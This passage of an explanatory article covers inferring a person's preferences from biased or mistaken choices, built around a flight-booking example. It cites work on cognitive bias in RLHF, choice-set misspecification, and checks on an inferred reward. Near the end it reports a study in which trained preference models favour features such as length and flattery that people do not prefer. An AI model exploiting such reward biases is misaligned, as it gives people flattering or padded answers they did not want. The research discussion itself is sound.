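For the same reason, changing β does little to correct a bias. The designer is equally likely to take either flight when saving two hours costs $1, which implies $0.50 an hour whatever β is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* instead varies β from one response to the next, so that responses probably influenced by a bias can count for less than others. This could help if some of the designer's choices were free of the bias, but all of them share it.

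Sometimes a biased result is good enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if experts' behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the experts would. A tool that learned from the designer would book flights about as well as he does, but would also repeat his mistake.

### When errors make behaviour more informative

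An observer who understands how someone errs can learn more about their preferences from their errors than from perfect choices. If two flights differ only in price, a perfectly rational person always takes the cheaper one, whether money matters to them a little or a lot. A person who makes random errors takes the more expensive flight more often when money matters less to them, so an observer who knows β, which describes how random their choices are, can infer how much money matters from how often they take it.

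Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. With enough data, every type of bias except one based on loss aversion could, at some strength, make people's choices more informative than perfectly rational choices.

In one test, a simulated driver merged into traffic while an observer tried to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to them. That behaviour gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the reward.

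An observer can benefit from a person's short-sightedness only if the observer knows about it. Suppose the person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the larger reward isn't much better. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, errors like this could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour.

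An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those who assumed noisy rationality. So it may be worth learning what kind of mistakes a designer makes, even if nobody can measure them precisely.

### Options that the person never noticed

An observer can also be wrong about what someone was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. The shopper never notices a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

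The worst errors occur when the person chooses the worst of the options that the observer assumes were available. Suppose the designer sees only two flights, ($9, 1 h) and ($12, 1 h), and takes the cheaper one. The observer thinks he chose from the traveller's original four flights, of which ($9, 1 h) is the most expensive, so it would conclude that he values an hour at $3 or more. If it didn't already know that people dislike paying, it might even conclude that he enjoys it.

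Freedman and colleagues used small grid worlds to simulate different kinds of mismatch between the options a person saw and the observer's list of those options. When the best option was available to the person and on the observer's list, average regret was close to zero. When the person missed the best option but the list included everything they did see, average regret was 0.23. When the person missed the best option and the list also left out some of what they saw, average regret was 2.06, and regret in one case was almost 25.

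They suggest that observers should therefore assume a long list of options. In the flight example, adding ($12, 1 h) to the list would show that the designer had turned down a higher price. But it wouldn't correct the estimate of $3 an hour, which comes from the cheaper flights he never saw. Recording what was on his screen would solve both problems if he read all of it.

### Checks on an inferred aim

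The most obvious check is whether the inferred aim predicts new choices, but the result depends on which choices are tested. Suppose the observer has learned w = 0.50 from the designer who adds an imaginary dollar to higher fares, using only pairs that save two hours. More pairs of that kind will confirm the estimate. But if a flight saves four hours for $3 more, the observer expects him to take it 27% of the time, and he actually takes it 50%. A hundred such choices would be enough to expose the error.

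Steinhardt and Evans point out that accurate predictions don't guarantee that the inferred preferences are right. Checking predictions against the designer's decisions would miss an error that the designer makes every time.

To catch that error, the observer needs a different kind of evidence. The observer could show him the same flights with times and prices in equal type, ask him to write down a value for an hour, or ask him to choose for a customer whose value is known. If the answers disagree by more than their standard errors, at least one of the observer's models is wrong. Agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the answers wouldn't all share the same bias. A written value and a set of ratings might well share one if he gave both on the same rushed afternoon.

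For language models, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a more targeted test. It creates pairs of answers that differ in one suspect feature, such as length, and compares people's preferences with those of a trained preference model. On average, the suspect features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The paper proposes adding such pairs to the training data to correct the models. The test can find biases that a model has exaggerated or picked up by accident, but not those that the people in the comparison share.

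It also helps to repeat the inference with several plausible models of the person and check whether the system would act differently. With the traveller's original four flights, the booking tool picks ($2, 5 h) whether an hour is worth $0.50 or $1, so the designer's bias does no harm in that choice. The two values lead to different bookings when the options are ($2, 5 h) and ($3.50, 3 h), so it is worth asking the designer about that pair again, with the times in larger type.
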